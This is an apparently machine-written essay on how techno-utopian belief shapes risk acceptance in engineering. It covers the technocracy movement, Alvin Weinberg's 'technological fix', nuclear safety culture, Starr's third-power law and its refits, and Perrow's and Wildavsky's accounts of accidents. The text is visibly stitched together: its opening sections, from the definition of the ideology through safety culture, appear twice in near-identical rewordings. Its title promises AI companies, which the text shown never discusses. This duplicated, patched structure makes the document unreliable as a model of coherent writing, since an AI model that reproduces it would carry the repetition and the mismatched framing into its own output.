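# Techno-utopian belief and the acceptance of risk in engineering, from nuclear power and spaceflight to AI companies

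## What techno-utopian ideology is and how it can touch safety decisions

Techno-utopian ideology is the shared belief that a technology will bring a vastly better society, held strongly enough to guide what a group does. Engineers, scientists and managers have held such beliefs about industrial machinery, nuclear reactors, rockets and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Several of their programmes were dangerous, and some killed people. Historians, sociologists and accident investigators have long asked why capable people went ahead despite hazards that look obvious in hindsight. One answer is that they believed too much in what they were building. A rival answer is that belief played only a small part, and they went ahead mainly because they had budgets to defend, deadlines to meet and governments that wanted results before another country got them.

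### The idea and its neighbours

*Technological Utopianism in American Culture* (1985), by the historian Howard Segal, is the standard history of the idea in the United States. It studies twenty-five people who published much the same picture of a future America between 1883 and 1933. Segal described these as visions "that, they were certain, technological progress would eventually make real" (quoted in VoegelinView's *On Technological Utopianism*). The best known is Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), whose hero wakes in the year 2000 to short working hours, nationalised industry and plenty for all. Most of the twenty-five were obscure, but one, Robert Thurston, had been the first president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Segal found that they were practical people who imagined more of the world they already had and meant their books as proposals.

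Techno-utopians differ from earlier utopian writers in their certainty. *A Way of Revealing* (Hall, 2009) draws on Segal to trace the change. In the seventeenth century, Francis Bacon gave science a great role in his ideal society but was wary enough of human beings to set limits on it. By the end of the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet thought utopia almost within reach and gave technology a larger part in it than anyone before him, though he also credited education, equality and the decline of religion. Hall cites the philosopher Bernard Gendron for the basic modern form of the view, that all or most social progress comes from the growth of technology. The VoegelinView essay adds a corollary, the hope that politics can turn into a technique. This matters for safety because regulators, courts and legislatures are part of politics, and someone with that hope may see them as a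 stage to get past.

How far such books represent anyone's views but their authors' is debatable. In an exchange of letters in the *New England Quarterly*, Segal said he read the utopian writings as expressions of views that many Americans held, while Stuart Levine, who had reviewed Segal's book, found the evidence too thin for a reader to judge some of the conclusions. Levine's worry applies with more force to engineers, because a novelist's hopes are poor evidence of what a plant manager believed when he signed a safety report.

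Techno-utopian ideology can share its language with ordinary optimism, commercial hype and government propaganda. Ordinary optimism is narrower, such as an engineer's expectation that a particular bridge will stand, and does not lead people to reorganise a country. Sellers can use utopian language without believing it, and will drop it when it stops selling. Government propaganda aims to influence what the public thinks, whatever the officials themselves believe. Insiders do believe an ideology, and their belief shows in which projects they choose, what they give up for them, and what they write to one another privately. Because a founder can believe a claim and also use it to sell, private papers and sacrifices are better evidence of belief than speeches.

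### Engineers with a programme

The technocracy movement is the clearest American example of people turning techno-utopian belief into a programme for engineers to carry out. Its leader, Howard Scott, was a persuasive talker with limited engineering training. In 1919 he helped to found the Technical Alliance, whose seventeen or so members included the economist Thorstein Veblen, the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz and the physicist Richard Tolman. The group soon faded, but in 1932, during the Depression, Scott and a few former members began gathering statistics on production in vacant rooms in Columbia University's industrial engineering department. Within months they were national news, and *The Technocrats' Magazine* appeared in 1933 at the height of the craze. They held that engineers would run society better than businessmen. Scott proposed replacing prices with energy certificates,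 which would give each citizen a share of the power available for production to spend on goods.

The historian Sean Johnston (2017), in *Technological parables and iconic illustrations*, traces the movement's creed back to a story that Scott told a New York newspaper in 1921. Passengers kept standing on the open platforms of streetcars, where they could fall. The companies put up signs, and the passengers stayed. Cities passed ordinances, and the passengers stayed. Then engineers built cars without platforms. Johnston boils down what Scott drew from this to four claims:

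- Technological change causes the problems of modern society and will in the end solve them.
- Redesigning people's surroundings changes their behaviour quickly.
- The conventional remedies, such as economics, politics and education, do not work.
- Only technically competent people can do the redesigning.

The streetcar story is sound safety advice. Designing a danger out of a machine usually works better than posting a warning beside it, and someone who shares Scott's beliefs might well build safer machines than a sceptic. The problem is the last two claims. Scott said that policemen, legislators and public service commissions "all took a hand but to no effect". Someone who believes that is generally true has little reason to welcome a regulator or listen to an objector without the right training.

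The American Engineering Council, which spoke for the established profession, publicly condemned Scott's technocrats in 1933, and most prominent engineers kept their distance from them. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* calls the movement "as much a faith and a grudge" as a political party. The technocrats never ran a dangerous machine, so they left no safety decisions to examine.

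Through the 1950s many scientists, engineers and officials expected nuclear reactors to drive ships, trains, aircraft and rockets and to make electricity cheap. They also expected radiation to improve crops and preserve food. In a speech that was diplomatic as well as hopeful, President Eisenhower told the United Nations in December 1953 that this most destructive of forces could become "a great boon for the benefit of all mankind". Three years later the founding states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wrote into its statute the aim of enlarging atomic energy's contribution to "peace, health and prosperity throughout the world". Hall, following the historian Leo Marx, dates a widespread disenchantment with technology to the years after Hiroshima, so the nuclear engineers held their hopes while much of the public was losing confidence in technology.

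Johnston finds Scott's creed again in Alvin Weinberg, one of the most senior of these engineers. Weinberg, a physicist, worked on the wartime atomic bomb project and then directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government nuclear energy laboratory, for many years. In 1965 he coined the phrase "technological fix" for a device that resolves a social problem with little or no change in how people behave. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) recounts that in 1966 he asked whether technology would solve all our social problems, and seemed to imply that it would. His examples included the atomic bomb to get round international negotiation, the intra-uterine device to get round cultural norms about family size, and air-conditioners in slums to prevent riots. Johnston has only circumstantial evidence that Weinberg got any of this from the technocrats, who had an active chapter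 in his native Chicago from 1933, but the arguments match closely.

A strong believer in technology can be frank about its hazards. Weinberg admired Rachel Carson's work on the pesticide DDT, and he talked openly about the unsolved problem of nuclear waste and about persistent safety problems in the design and management of reactors. He thought technology would solve those problems too. Whether belief distorts someone's estimate of a danger therefore has to be judged case by case.

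### The words for a safety decision

A belief does harm or good only through decisions, and a decision about danger has several parts. Hazard assessment is working out what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Risk acceptance is the decision to go ahead although harm is possible, whether or not anyone knows the size of the risk. Dissent is an objection on safety grounds from someone inside the programme or under contract to it, such as a staff scientist or a supplier's engineer, but not from an outside protester. External oversight means checks by bodies the programme does not control, such as regulators, courts, legislatures and outside testers. An internal safety office does not count as external, however good it is, because the programme's own managers set its budget.

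The remaining term, safety culture, dates from a 1986 report on the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in the Soviet Union. The report was by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the IAEA's director general. The group expanded on the term in 1988 and devoted a publication to it in 1991 (IAEA, 1998). That publication, *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991), notes that the group had found no consensus on what the phrase meant. It defines safety culture as the assembly of characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensures that nuclear safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance".

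The experts tried hard to make this concrete. An operator should state in writing that safety overrides production and project schedules where necessary. Large organizations should have independent internal units that monitor safety and report to senior management. Governments should give regulators enough staff, money and power, and freedom from undue interference. The experts also expected everyone in the industry to answer "But this is what we do already", so they added questions for self-examination and warned against treating them as a yes/no checklist.

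The phrase "safety culture" spread far beyond reactors. The sociologist Susan Silbey, in *Talking about safety and culture*, counted more than 2,250 articles that used it between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the decade before and none before 1980. Her longer review of this literature, *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009), sorts it by what the writers take culture to be. Some treat it as an attitude in people's heads that causes or prevents accidents, and others as a system that managers can engineer. A smaller group, mostly sociologists, think culture emerges from how people work and quarrel together and can't be installed on purpose. Silbey agrees with this group. She also objects to the other approaches on political grounds, because writing about safety culture tends to blame the workers with the least authority and leave out conflicts of interest and differences of power inside the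 organization. She thinks it is no coincidence that the phrase, which moved responsibility back towards individuals, caught on while governments were taking apart an older system of regulation, insurance and shared liability.

Some of this criticism applies to the 1991 publication. It begins by tracing almost every problem at a nuclear plant to human error, and it calls the response of individuals especially important. But it also places duties on governments and senior managers, which much of the later literature leaves out. I think most readers would agree that Silbey has the stronger argument on enforcement.

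## What techno-utopian ideology is and how it can touch safety decisions

Techno-utopian ideology is the shared belief that a technology will bring a vastly better society, held strongly enough to guide what a group does. Engineers, scientists and managers have held such beliefs about industrial machinery, nuclear reactors, rockets and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Several of their programmes were dangerous, and some killed people. Historians, sociologists and accident investigators have long asked why capable people went ahead despite hazards that look obvious in hindsight. One answer is that they believed too much in what they were building. A rival answer is that belief played only a small part, and that they went ahead because they had budgets to defend, deadlines to meet and governments that wanted results before another country got them.

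### The idea and its neighbours

The standard history of the idea in the United States is *Technological Utopianism in American Culture* (1985), by the historian Howard Segal. Segal studied twenty-five people who published much the same picture of a future America between 1883 and 1933. He described these as visions "that, they were certain, technological progress would eventually make real" (quoted in VoegelinView's *On Technological Utopianism*). The best known is Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), whose hero wakes in the year 2000 to short working hours, nationalised industry and plenty for all. Most of the twenty-five were obscure, but one, Robert Thurston, had been the first president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Segal found that they were practical people who imagined an extension of the world they already had and meant their books as proposals.

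Techno-utopians are more certain than earlier utopian writers were. Hall (2009), in *A Way of Revealing*, draws on Segal to trace the change. In the seventeenth century, Francis Bacon gave science a great role in his ideal society but set limits on it because he was wary of human beings. By the end of the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet thought utopia was almost within reach and gave technology a larger part in it than anyone before him, though he also credited education, equality and the decline of religion. Hall uses the philosopher Bernard Gendron's simple statement of the modern view, that all or most social progress comes from the growth of technology. The VoegelinView essay adds a corollary that matters for safety, the hope that politics can turn into a technique. Someone with that hope may see regulators, courts and legislatures, which are part of politics, as a stage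 to get past.

It is debatable how far such books represent anyone's views but their authors'. In an exchange of letters in the *New England Quarterly*, Segal said he read the utopian writings as expressions of views that many Americans held. Stuart Levine, who had reviewed Segal's book, found the evidence too thin for a reader to judge some of its conclusions. Levine's concern applies more strongly to engineers, because a novel, though good evidence of its author's hopes, is poor evidence of what a plant manager believed when signing a safety report.

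Techno-utopian ideology differs from ordinary optimism, commercial hype and government propaganda, though all of them can use the same vocabulary. Ordinary optimism is narrower. A bridge engineer who expects the bridge to stand has an opinion about one job, not a reason to reorganise a country. Commercial hype can borrow all the utopian language, but the seller need not believe any of it and will drop it when it stops selling. Government propaganda aims to shape what the public thinks, whatever the officials themselves believe. People who hold an ideology do believe it, and their belief shows in which projects they choose, what they give up for them, and what they write to one another in private. In practice these categories overlap. A founder can believe a claim and also use it to sell, so private papers and sacrifices are better evidence of belief than speeches.

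### Engineers with a programme

The technocracy movement is the clearest American example of techno-utopian belief turned into a programme for engineers to carry out. Its leader, Howard Scott, was a persuasive talker with limited engineering training who helped found the Technical Alliance in 1919. The group's members, about seventeen in all, included the economist Thorstein Veblen, the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz and the physicist Richard Tolman. It soon faded, but in 1932, during the Depression, Scott and a few former members began gathering production statistics at Columbia University's industrial engineering department, and within months they were national news. They held that engineers would run society better than businessmen or politicians. Scott proposed replacing prices with energy certificates, which would give each citizen a share of the energy available for production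 to spend on goods.

The historian Sean Johnston (2017), in *Technological parables and iconic illustrations*, traces the movement's creed back to a story that Scott told a New York newspaper in 1921. Passengers kept standing on the open platforms of streetcars, where they could fall. Signs did not stop them, and neither did ordinances. Then engineers built cars without platforms. Johnston boils down what Scott preached to four claims:

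- Technological change causes the problems of modern society and will in the end solve them.
- Redesigning people's surroundings changes their behaviour quickly.
- The conventional remedies, such as economics, politics and education, do not work.
- Only technically competent people can do the redesigning.

Scott's streetcar story is sound safety advice, because designing a danger out of a machine usually works better than posting a warning beside it. Someone who shares his beliefs might well build safer machines than a sceptic would. But Scott also said that policemen, legislators and public service commissions "all took a hand but to no effect". Someone who takes that as a general truth has little reason to welcome a regulator, or to listen to an objector without the right training.

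Most established engineers kept their distance from the technocrats, and the American Engineering Council, an influential professional body, publicly condemned them in 1933. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* calls the movement "as much a faith and a grudge" as a political party. The technocrats never ran a dangerous machine, so they left no safety decisions to examine.

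Through the 1950s, many scientists, engineers and officials expected atomic energy to power ships, trains, aircraft and rockets, make electricity cheap, improve crops and preserve food. President Eisenhower told the United Nations in December 1953 that this most destructive of forces could become "a great boon for the benefit of all mankind", a statement that was diplomatic as well as hopeful. Hall, following the historian Leo Marx, dates a widespread disenchantment with technology to the years after Hiroshima, so the nuclear enthusiasts kept their hopes while much of the public was losing confidence in technology.

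Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, finds Scott's creed again in Alvin Weinberg, one of the most senior of these enthusiasts. Weinberg was a physicist who worked on the wartime atomic bomb project and later directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government nuclear energy laboratory, for many years. In 1965 he coined the phrase "technological fix" for a device that solves a social problem with little or no change in people's behavior. In 1966 he asked whether technology would solve all our social problems, and seemed to imply that it would. His examples included the atomic bomb as a way around international negotiation, the intra-uterine device as a way around cultural norms about family size, and air-conditioners in slums to prevent riots. Johnston has only circumstantial evidence that Weinberg got any of this from the technocrats (a chapter was active in his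 native Chicago from 1933), but the arguments match closely.

Weinberg believed strongly in technology but was frank about its hazards. He admired Rachel Carson's work on the pesticide DDT, and he talked openly about the unsolved problem of nuclear waste and about persistent safety problems in the design and management of reactors, though he thought technology would solve those too. His example shows that strong belief doesn't always blind people to hazards. Whether it distorts their estimate of a particular danger has to be checked case by case.

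### The words for a safety decision

A belief does harm or good only through decisions, and a decision about danger has several parts. Hazard assessment is working out what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Risk acceptance is the decision to go ahead although harm is possible, whether or not anyone knows the size of the risk. Dissent is an objection on safety grounds from someone inside the programme or under contract to it, such as a staff scientist or a supplier's engineer. Protests by outsiders do not count as dissent here. External oversight means checks by bodies that the programme does not control, such as regulators, courts, legislatures and outside testers. An internal safety office, however good, is not external because the programme's own managers set its budget.

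The remaining term, safety culture, came out of the nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose statute commits it to enlarging atomic energy's contribution to "peace, health and prosperity throughout the world", also has a panel of safety experts, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group. The panel introduced the term in a 1986 report on the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in the Soviet Union. According to IAEA (1998), it expanded on the term in 1988 and devoted a publication to it, *Safety Culture*, in 1991. In it, the panel admitted that it had found no consensus on what the phrase meant. It defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that together ensure nuclear safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance" (IAEA, 1991).

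The experts tried to make this concrete. They recommended that operators state in writing that safety overrides production and project schedules where necessary, and that large organizations have independent internal units that monitor safety and report to senior management. They also recommended that governments give regulators enough staff, money and power, and freedom from undue interference. They expected everyone in the industry to answer "But this is what we do already", so they attached questions for self-examination and warned against treating them as a yes/no checklist.

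The phrase "safety culture" spread far beyond reactors. The sociologist Susan Silbey, in *Talking about safety and culture*, counted more than 2,250 articles that used it between 2000 and 2007, against 570 in the decade before and none before 1980. Her longer review, *Taming Prometheus* (2009), sorts this literature by what the writers take culture to be. Some treat it as an attitude in people's heads that causes or prevents accidents, and others as a system that managers can engineer. A third group, mostly sociologists, thinks culture emerges from how people work and argue together, and that nobody can install it on purpose. Silbey sides with the third group. She objects to the other two on political as well as theoretical grounds, because talk of culture often puts responsibility on the workers with the least authority and leaves out conflicts of interest and differences of power inside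 the organization. In her account, the phrase caught on after decades of attack on an older system of regulation, insurance and shared liability, and it moved responsibility back towards individuals.

Some of this criticism applies to the 1991 publication, which begins by tracing almost every problem at a nuclear plant to human error and calls the response of individuals especially important. But it also places duties on governments and senior managers, which much of the later talk that Silbey describes leaves out. Her case is strongest on enforcement. A written policy that safety comes first is easy to adopt, but it has no effect unless somebody has the authority to stop work against the wishes of the people responsible for output. Silbey argues that competing interests and rival centres of power within an organization can make a technology safer, which is close to the opposite of asking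 everyone to share one attitude.

Researchers still disagree about what safety culture is. Henriqson et al. (2014), in *The constitution and effects of safety culture as an object*, treat it as a product of the way experts talk about preventing accidents, like "human error". Le Coze (2019), in *How safety culture can make us think*, found the concept still contentious after almost three decades. Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, lists several definitions in *What is safety culture?* and concedes that none is universal. To describe what an organization does, it is enough to define safety culture as the shared habits and priorities that decide how the organization treats danger in daily work. Safety culture in this sense can be observed, but calling it "bad" doesn't explain anything until someone shows where the habits came from.

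### Known risks and underestimated ones

The 1991 definition doesn't account for mistaken beliefs about hazards. An organization can give a hazard all the attention it thinks the hazard deserves and still be wrong about it. A decision that looks reckless can therefore come from either neglecting a hazard or misjudging it.

A hypothetical programme has a benefit worth *B* and a probability *p* of an accident that would cause a loss of *L*. A simple rule is to go ahead if *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, which means *p* must be below *B*/*L*. If the benefit is 10 units and the loss is 1,000, the highest tolerable probability is 1 in 100, so a team facing a true probability of 1 in 50 ought to stop. It may go ahead because its engineers underestimate the risk and put the probability at 1 in 200. Or its engineers may estimate the probability correctly, but the team accepts the known risk because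 it values the future it is building at 100 units, which raises the tolerable probability to 1 in 10.

A launch looks the same from outside whether the team underestimated the risk or knowingly accepted it, but the remedies differ. Better data, independent calculation and a hearing for the engineer who doubts the figure can all correct an underestimate, but they won't move a team that already has the right figure and thinks the benefit is worth the risk. The argument with that team is about values and who has the right to decide. The rule itself is crude here, because it adds everyone's gains and losses into one sum. It doesn't distinguish an astronaut who knows the odds and has agreed to the risk from a family living downwind of a test who were never told the odds. Managers can also know the true figure and publish a lower one, in which case insiders knowingly accept a risk on behalf of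 people who underestimate it.

Utopian belief could bias the estimate of *p*, or it could leave that estimate alone and increase *B*. If the promised benefit is large enough, the rule will permit almost any danger. Delay then looks like a harm, since each year of caution postpones the benefit.

To find out what happened in a given programme, one has to examine its hazard estimates, how it treated objectors, and how it responded to outside checks. It matters who made the estimates, whether they changed after bad news, and whether the private figures matched the public ones. Managers may have answered objectors, ignored them, or moved them to other work. The programme's leaders may have accepted outside checks, narrowed them, or arranged to avoid them.

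Even good answers to these questions leave the cause uncertain, because belief, money, schedule and national rivalry usually push people towards the same decision. Weinberg urged the American government to turn its laboratories towards social problems. He seems to have been sincere, but he also directed one of those laboratories, and its budget stood to gain. Belief and money also influence each other, since enthusiasts seek out jobs in the field, and people whose salaries depend on a technology have reason to grow enthusiastic about it. If an engineer shades an estimate the week before a deadline, in a race with a rival power, on a project he thinks will transform human life, any of the four motives could explain it. The useful cases are those in which only some of the motives were present, for instance where believers had no deadline, or where contractors under the same deadline did not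 share the belief.

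## What theories predict about belief and risk

Techno-utopian belief could change a safety decision in four ways. It could raise the expected benefit, lower the estimated chance of harm, make objectors look ignorant or disloyal, or make regulators look like obstacles to human welfare.

Psychologists have a compact formula for the part of this that happens inside one person's head. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, write it as:

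RT = PB − b × PR

RT is the person's willingness to take the risk, PB is the benefit they perceive, PR is the risk they perceive, and b is the weight they give to risk. Belief in a technology could raise PB or lower PR. It might also lower b, if people start to see themselves as pioneers who are supposed to live with danger. The formula leaves out other people's opinions, even though most safety decisions in a large programme involve someone saying no.

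### A larger benefit

The simple ceiling of *B*/*L* on the accident probability *p* is only good for small benefits. When *B* is as large as *L* it reaches 1, which would make certain disaster acceptable, because the rule counts the benefit even if the accident happens. If the benefit arrives only when things go well, the team should proceed when (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, so *p* must be below *B*/(*B* + *L*). With a loss of 1,000 units, the ceiling moves like this:

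| Expected benefit | Highest acceptable probability of the accident |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 100 |
| 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 9,000 | 9 in 10 |

The only change from the top row to the bottom row is that the team expects more of the future. Nobody has tested a valve or found a new way for the machine to fail. Engineers can measure the output of a power station, but they can't measure a transformed society that does not exist yet, so nothing stops *B* from growing.

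The same reasoning applies to delay. Suppose a year of extra safety work would cut the chance of the accident from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100. If the accident would cause a loss of 1,000 units, the work reduces the expected loss by 10 units. If the technology will bring 5 units of benefit a year, the work is worth the delay. If the team expects 100 units a year, it will expect the delay to give up ten times as much as the work saves, and a conscientious believer will want to skip the work.

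Strong belief can also favour caution if an accident would end the whole programme and all its future benefits. Reducing the probability of such an accident by one percentage point then saves a hundredth of those benefits. If the 100 units a year would continue for more than about a century, that saving is worth more than the year lost. Two people with equally high hopes can therefore disagree about how fast to proceed because they have different views on whether the good future would survive a disaster. Segal's utopian writers were certain that progress would eventually bring that future, so they had little reason to fear that a disaster would prevent it.

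*B* can also be a company's expected profit or a government's expected prestige. These raise the ceiling in the same way, so a high tolerance for danger is not by itself evidence of utopian belief.

### Starr's third-power law

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean and an advocate of nuclear power, tried to estimate from past behaviour how much risk people will accept for a given benefit. His paper in *Science* assumed that national accident records reveal a society's settled preferences. He compared miners' accident rates with their wages, and deaths from activities such as driving and flying with estimates of what those activities were worth. He found that the acceptability of risk is "crudely proportional to the third power of the benefits (real or imagined)" (quoted in Otway and Cohen 1975, *Revealed Preferences*). Doubling the benefit would then multiply the accepted risk by eight,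 rather than by two as under the *B*/*L* rule. Starr also concluded that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

If Starr's law held for imagined benefits as well as real ones, techno-utopian belief would lead people to accept much greater risks. But Starr's data could not support the part about imagined benefits. Accident statistics and wage tables record what happened but, as Otway and Cohen point out, cannot show how people perceived the risks and benefits at the time.

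Otway and Cohen then refitted the curves to Starr's own data. Most of a miner's wage pays for labour, so they subtracted two dollars an hour as basic pay and treated the rest as compensation for danger. That part rose with risk roughly in a straight line. They also noted that small coal mines had more accidents than large ones and generally paid less, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that wages compensate for risk. For voluntary activities, the best-fitting power was 1.8. Starr's curve for involuntary risks had four points, but he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit figure. The other three gave roughly a sixth power.

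| Data | Accepted risk rises with | Effect of doubling the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's original reading | third power of benefit | 8 times the risk |
| Refit, voluntary activities | power of 1.8 | about 3.5 times |
| Refit, involuntary activities | about the sixth power | about 64 times |
| Refit, miners' danger pay | straight line | about twice |

The exponent ranges from 1 to 6 depending on which data points one keeps, so it cannot support predictions. The inputs were also unreliable. Starr valued electric power at about $1,000 a year per American, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100. They still thought that perceived benefit and perceived cost were clearly related, though not in a simple mathematical way, and they credited Starr with the caveats that others who cited him had dropped.

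The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had attacked the paper much earlier, in The Washington Post's *Atomic Risk Hard to Rate In Terms of Electrocution* (1970). Starr had used the deaths associated with conventional electricity, four a year for each large power station, as the standard for nuclear plants. If a nuclear catastrophe killed ten people, a plant could have one every two and a half years and still meet the standard, and the owner's fear of losing the plant would be the stricter limit. Lederberg replied that nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500. With 500 deaths, the plant would have to run 125 years between catastrophes. He added that Starr had left out fetal injury and genetic mutation, and that householders can pay for safer wiring but cannot buy personal protection from a reactor. "We dare not confide our futures to irrepressible or even tempered optimists,"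 he wrote. Starr agreed with the sentence but said that it applied equally to pessimists.

Another way to test the law is to ask people directly. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues had members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, judge thirty activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Some judged the benefits and others the risks, and everyone then said how many times safer each item would have to be, or how many times riskier it could be, to be acceptable. Acceptable risk rose with perceived benefit, but weakly, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the exercise in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online, the correlations were −0.19 and −0.12, and neither differed reliably from zero. The samples were small and the raters were members of the public judging familiar things,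 so neither study shows how engineers weigh the risks of a project they have worked on for ten years. Still, the results give the third-power law little support. The *B*/*L* argument is still logically valid, but the size of the effect in real programmes is unknown.

### A lower estimate of harm

In the *B*/*L* calculation, a careful engineer would keep the benefit separate from the probability. Hope can influence the probability estimate because there is so little data on a new machine. After *n* trials without an accident, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of an accident per trial is below about 3/*n*. Thirty flights without an accident rule out a rate worse than about 1 in 10, and a thousand reactor-years without a meltdown are still consistent with a true rate of 1 in 400 per reactor-year. Any lower figure has to come from reasoning about the parts and how they fail,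 and that reasoning depends on what the analyst thinks to include.

A single event that disables several safeguards at once is the easiest thing to leave out of a risk estimate. If two shutdown systems each fail once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands. But if a fire that disables both breaks out once in 10,000 demands, they will fail together about 100 times as often. Someone who is sure that the design is sound has less reason to look for such events.

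Actual estimates have differed by far more than that. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the historian Thomas Wellock (2021), describes a dispute in the American nuclear industry over the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail. General Electric, which sold reactors, put it at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000, so even their lowest estimate was about forty billion times higher than the company's. A technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency in charge of nuclear power, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". We can't tell from the figure alone whether the company believed it or found it convenient.

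A team can also drift into a low estimate of risk without any vision. Diane Vaughan calls this normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a known flaw as acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong. The theory of belief therefore has to predict more than low estimates. If hope lowers the estimates, they should be most optimistic early on, when data are scarce and expectations are highest, and they should be too low even among people with nothing to gain from a low figure.

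### Objectors and regulators

How much a warning should change engineers' estimate of a risk depends on their opinion of the person who gives it. Suppose engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance that a seal is faulty, and a colleague objects to using it. If they think the colleague would object 80 per cent of the time when a seal is faulty and 10 per cent of the time when it is sound, they should raise their estimate to about 7.5 per cent, which may be enough to stop work. If they think the colleague would object 80 per cent of the time whether or not the seal is faulty, the objection gives them no information and their estimate should stay at 1 per cent. Two teams can therefore reason correctly from the same warning and reach different estimates because they have different opinions of the objector.

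Techno-utopian belief gives people a reason to hold a low opinion of objectors. If they think that anyone who understands the technology must want it, they will conclude that an objector either doesn't understand it or wants something else. Wellock recounts that Starr thought excessive caution among nuclear experts had produced a generation of "nuclear hypochondriacs", a label implying that their complaints are not evidence of danger. Starr meant the public, and his remedy was to compare risks in numbers, not to silence anyone. But dismissing a staff engineer's concerns in the same way would cut off information that could correct a low estimate of risk, and overconfidence would then reinforce itself.

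Managers with a deadline also overrule objectors, so treating dissenters badly does not in itself show belief, though the details of how they are treated might. A manager who is short of time would probably welcome an objection that is easy to address and overrule a harder one with some embarrassment. A believer is more likely to resent both and to question the objector's competence or loyalty.

The calculation about delay leads to a case against regulators. If a technology will bring 100 units of welfare a year and a year of tests saves 10, a regulator who insists on the tests causes a net loss of 90 units. Someone who accepts those figures can resist oversight with a clear conscience and in humanitarian language. Lederberg's column in The Washington Post started from the opposite premise, that the sponsors of an untried technology should carry the burden of its risks because consumers cannot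 protect themselves. People who accept that rule will want proof of the promised benefits before they agree to be exposed to the risks.

Companies without techno-utopian beliefs also resist regulation, but financial motives and belief should produce different patterns of resistance. A firm concerned with cost should oppose expensive rules and care little about inexpensive ones, and it may even want a regulator if official approval reassures customers. Believers who see oversight as harmful in principle should oppose inexpensive checks too, and use the same language in private memos as in public.

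### Accounts that need no belief

The obvious rival explanation to techno-utopian belief is production pressure, in which deadlines, budgets and competitors push people to spend less time on safety. It can act on all four routes even if no one involved holds utopian beliefs. A contract raises the benefit of going ahead, a deadline encourages a favourable reading of the data, and both make objectors and inspectors unwelcome.

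In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow looks for the cause of accidents in the structure of the system. He developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which much of the core melted. In a complex system, parts can interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that nobody can step in before a failure spreads. Perrow argues that when a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one. He thought that people at every level of the company running the plant had not tried very hard to prevent accidents, but that trying harder would not be enough.

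*Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow, 2011) granted that regulation, design, training and what Perrow called mindfulness could always do more, but held that some systems are "just too dangerous to exist". If he is right, engineers' attitudes matter less than most accident reports suggest, and a plant full of sceptics should in time have the same accident as a plant full of enthusiasts. The safety decision that counts is then whether to build the system. Perrow attributed that decision to elites, who he said were creating more and more systems with catastrophic potential. His theory explains why such systems fail much better than it explains why elites want them, and belief could still influence what elites want, alongside profit and power.

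Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, suspects dishonesty behind low cost forecasts. In 2002 he and two colleagues compared forecast and final costs for 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects. Final costs exceeded the forecast in nine projects out of ten, and the average across all projects was 28 per cent above forecast. They argued that honest errors would include overestimates as well as underestimates and would shrink as forecasters learned, but nearly all of these errors were underestimates, and they had not shrunk in seventy years. They concluded that promoters understate costs on purpose because projects that look cheap win approval. Flyvbjerg later attributed some of the underestimation to optimism, mainly where political pressure on forecasters is weak.

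Honest people can produce some of the same pattern. If ten teams make honest but imprecise estimates and a ministry funds the cheapest project, the winning estimate will usually be too low, because the ministry is likely to pick a team that underestimated. Flyvbjerg's data concern money, so applying his argument to accident probabilities is an inference, but a reasonable one, since a programme that needs a licence has the same motive to publish a comforting figure for accidents as for costs. If insiders used higher figures among themselves than they published, that would point to deliberate understatement, because people who believed the published figures would have no reason to use different ones in private.

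### Risk-taking as a source of safety

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky rejected the assumption, common to all these accounts, that going ahead in the face of danger needs a special explanation. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* about Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) argued that "without error there is no learning," and that a rule forbidding a technology until someone proves it harmless forbids everything new and would have ruled out the steam engine. In his view, safety comes from experience, because first models are rarely reliable and later ones improve as people find and fix the faults. Fewer trials therefore leave more faults in place.

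Wildavsky's second argument is about cost. People can imagine far more disasters than ever happen, and guarding against all of them is so expensive that small firms drop out. The large organizations that remain respond to surprises slowly and uniformly, which makes a rare failure more likely to be a catastrophe. Wildavsky called preventing harm beforehand anticipation, and the capacity to recover from it resilience. He wanted a balance between the two with more weight on resilience, and with money and variety kept in reserve. He said he was not an advocate of nuclear power and would have wanted to limit it if it seemed likely to dominate the energy supply. In *Searching for Safety*, where he developed the argument, he agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

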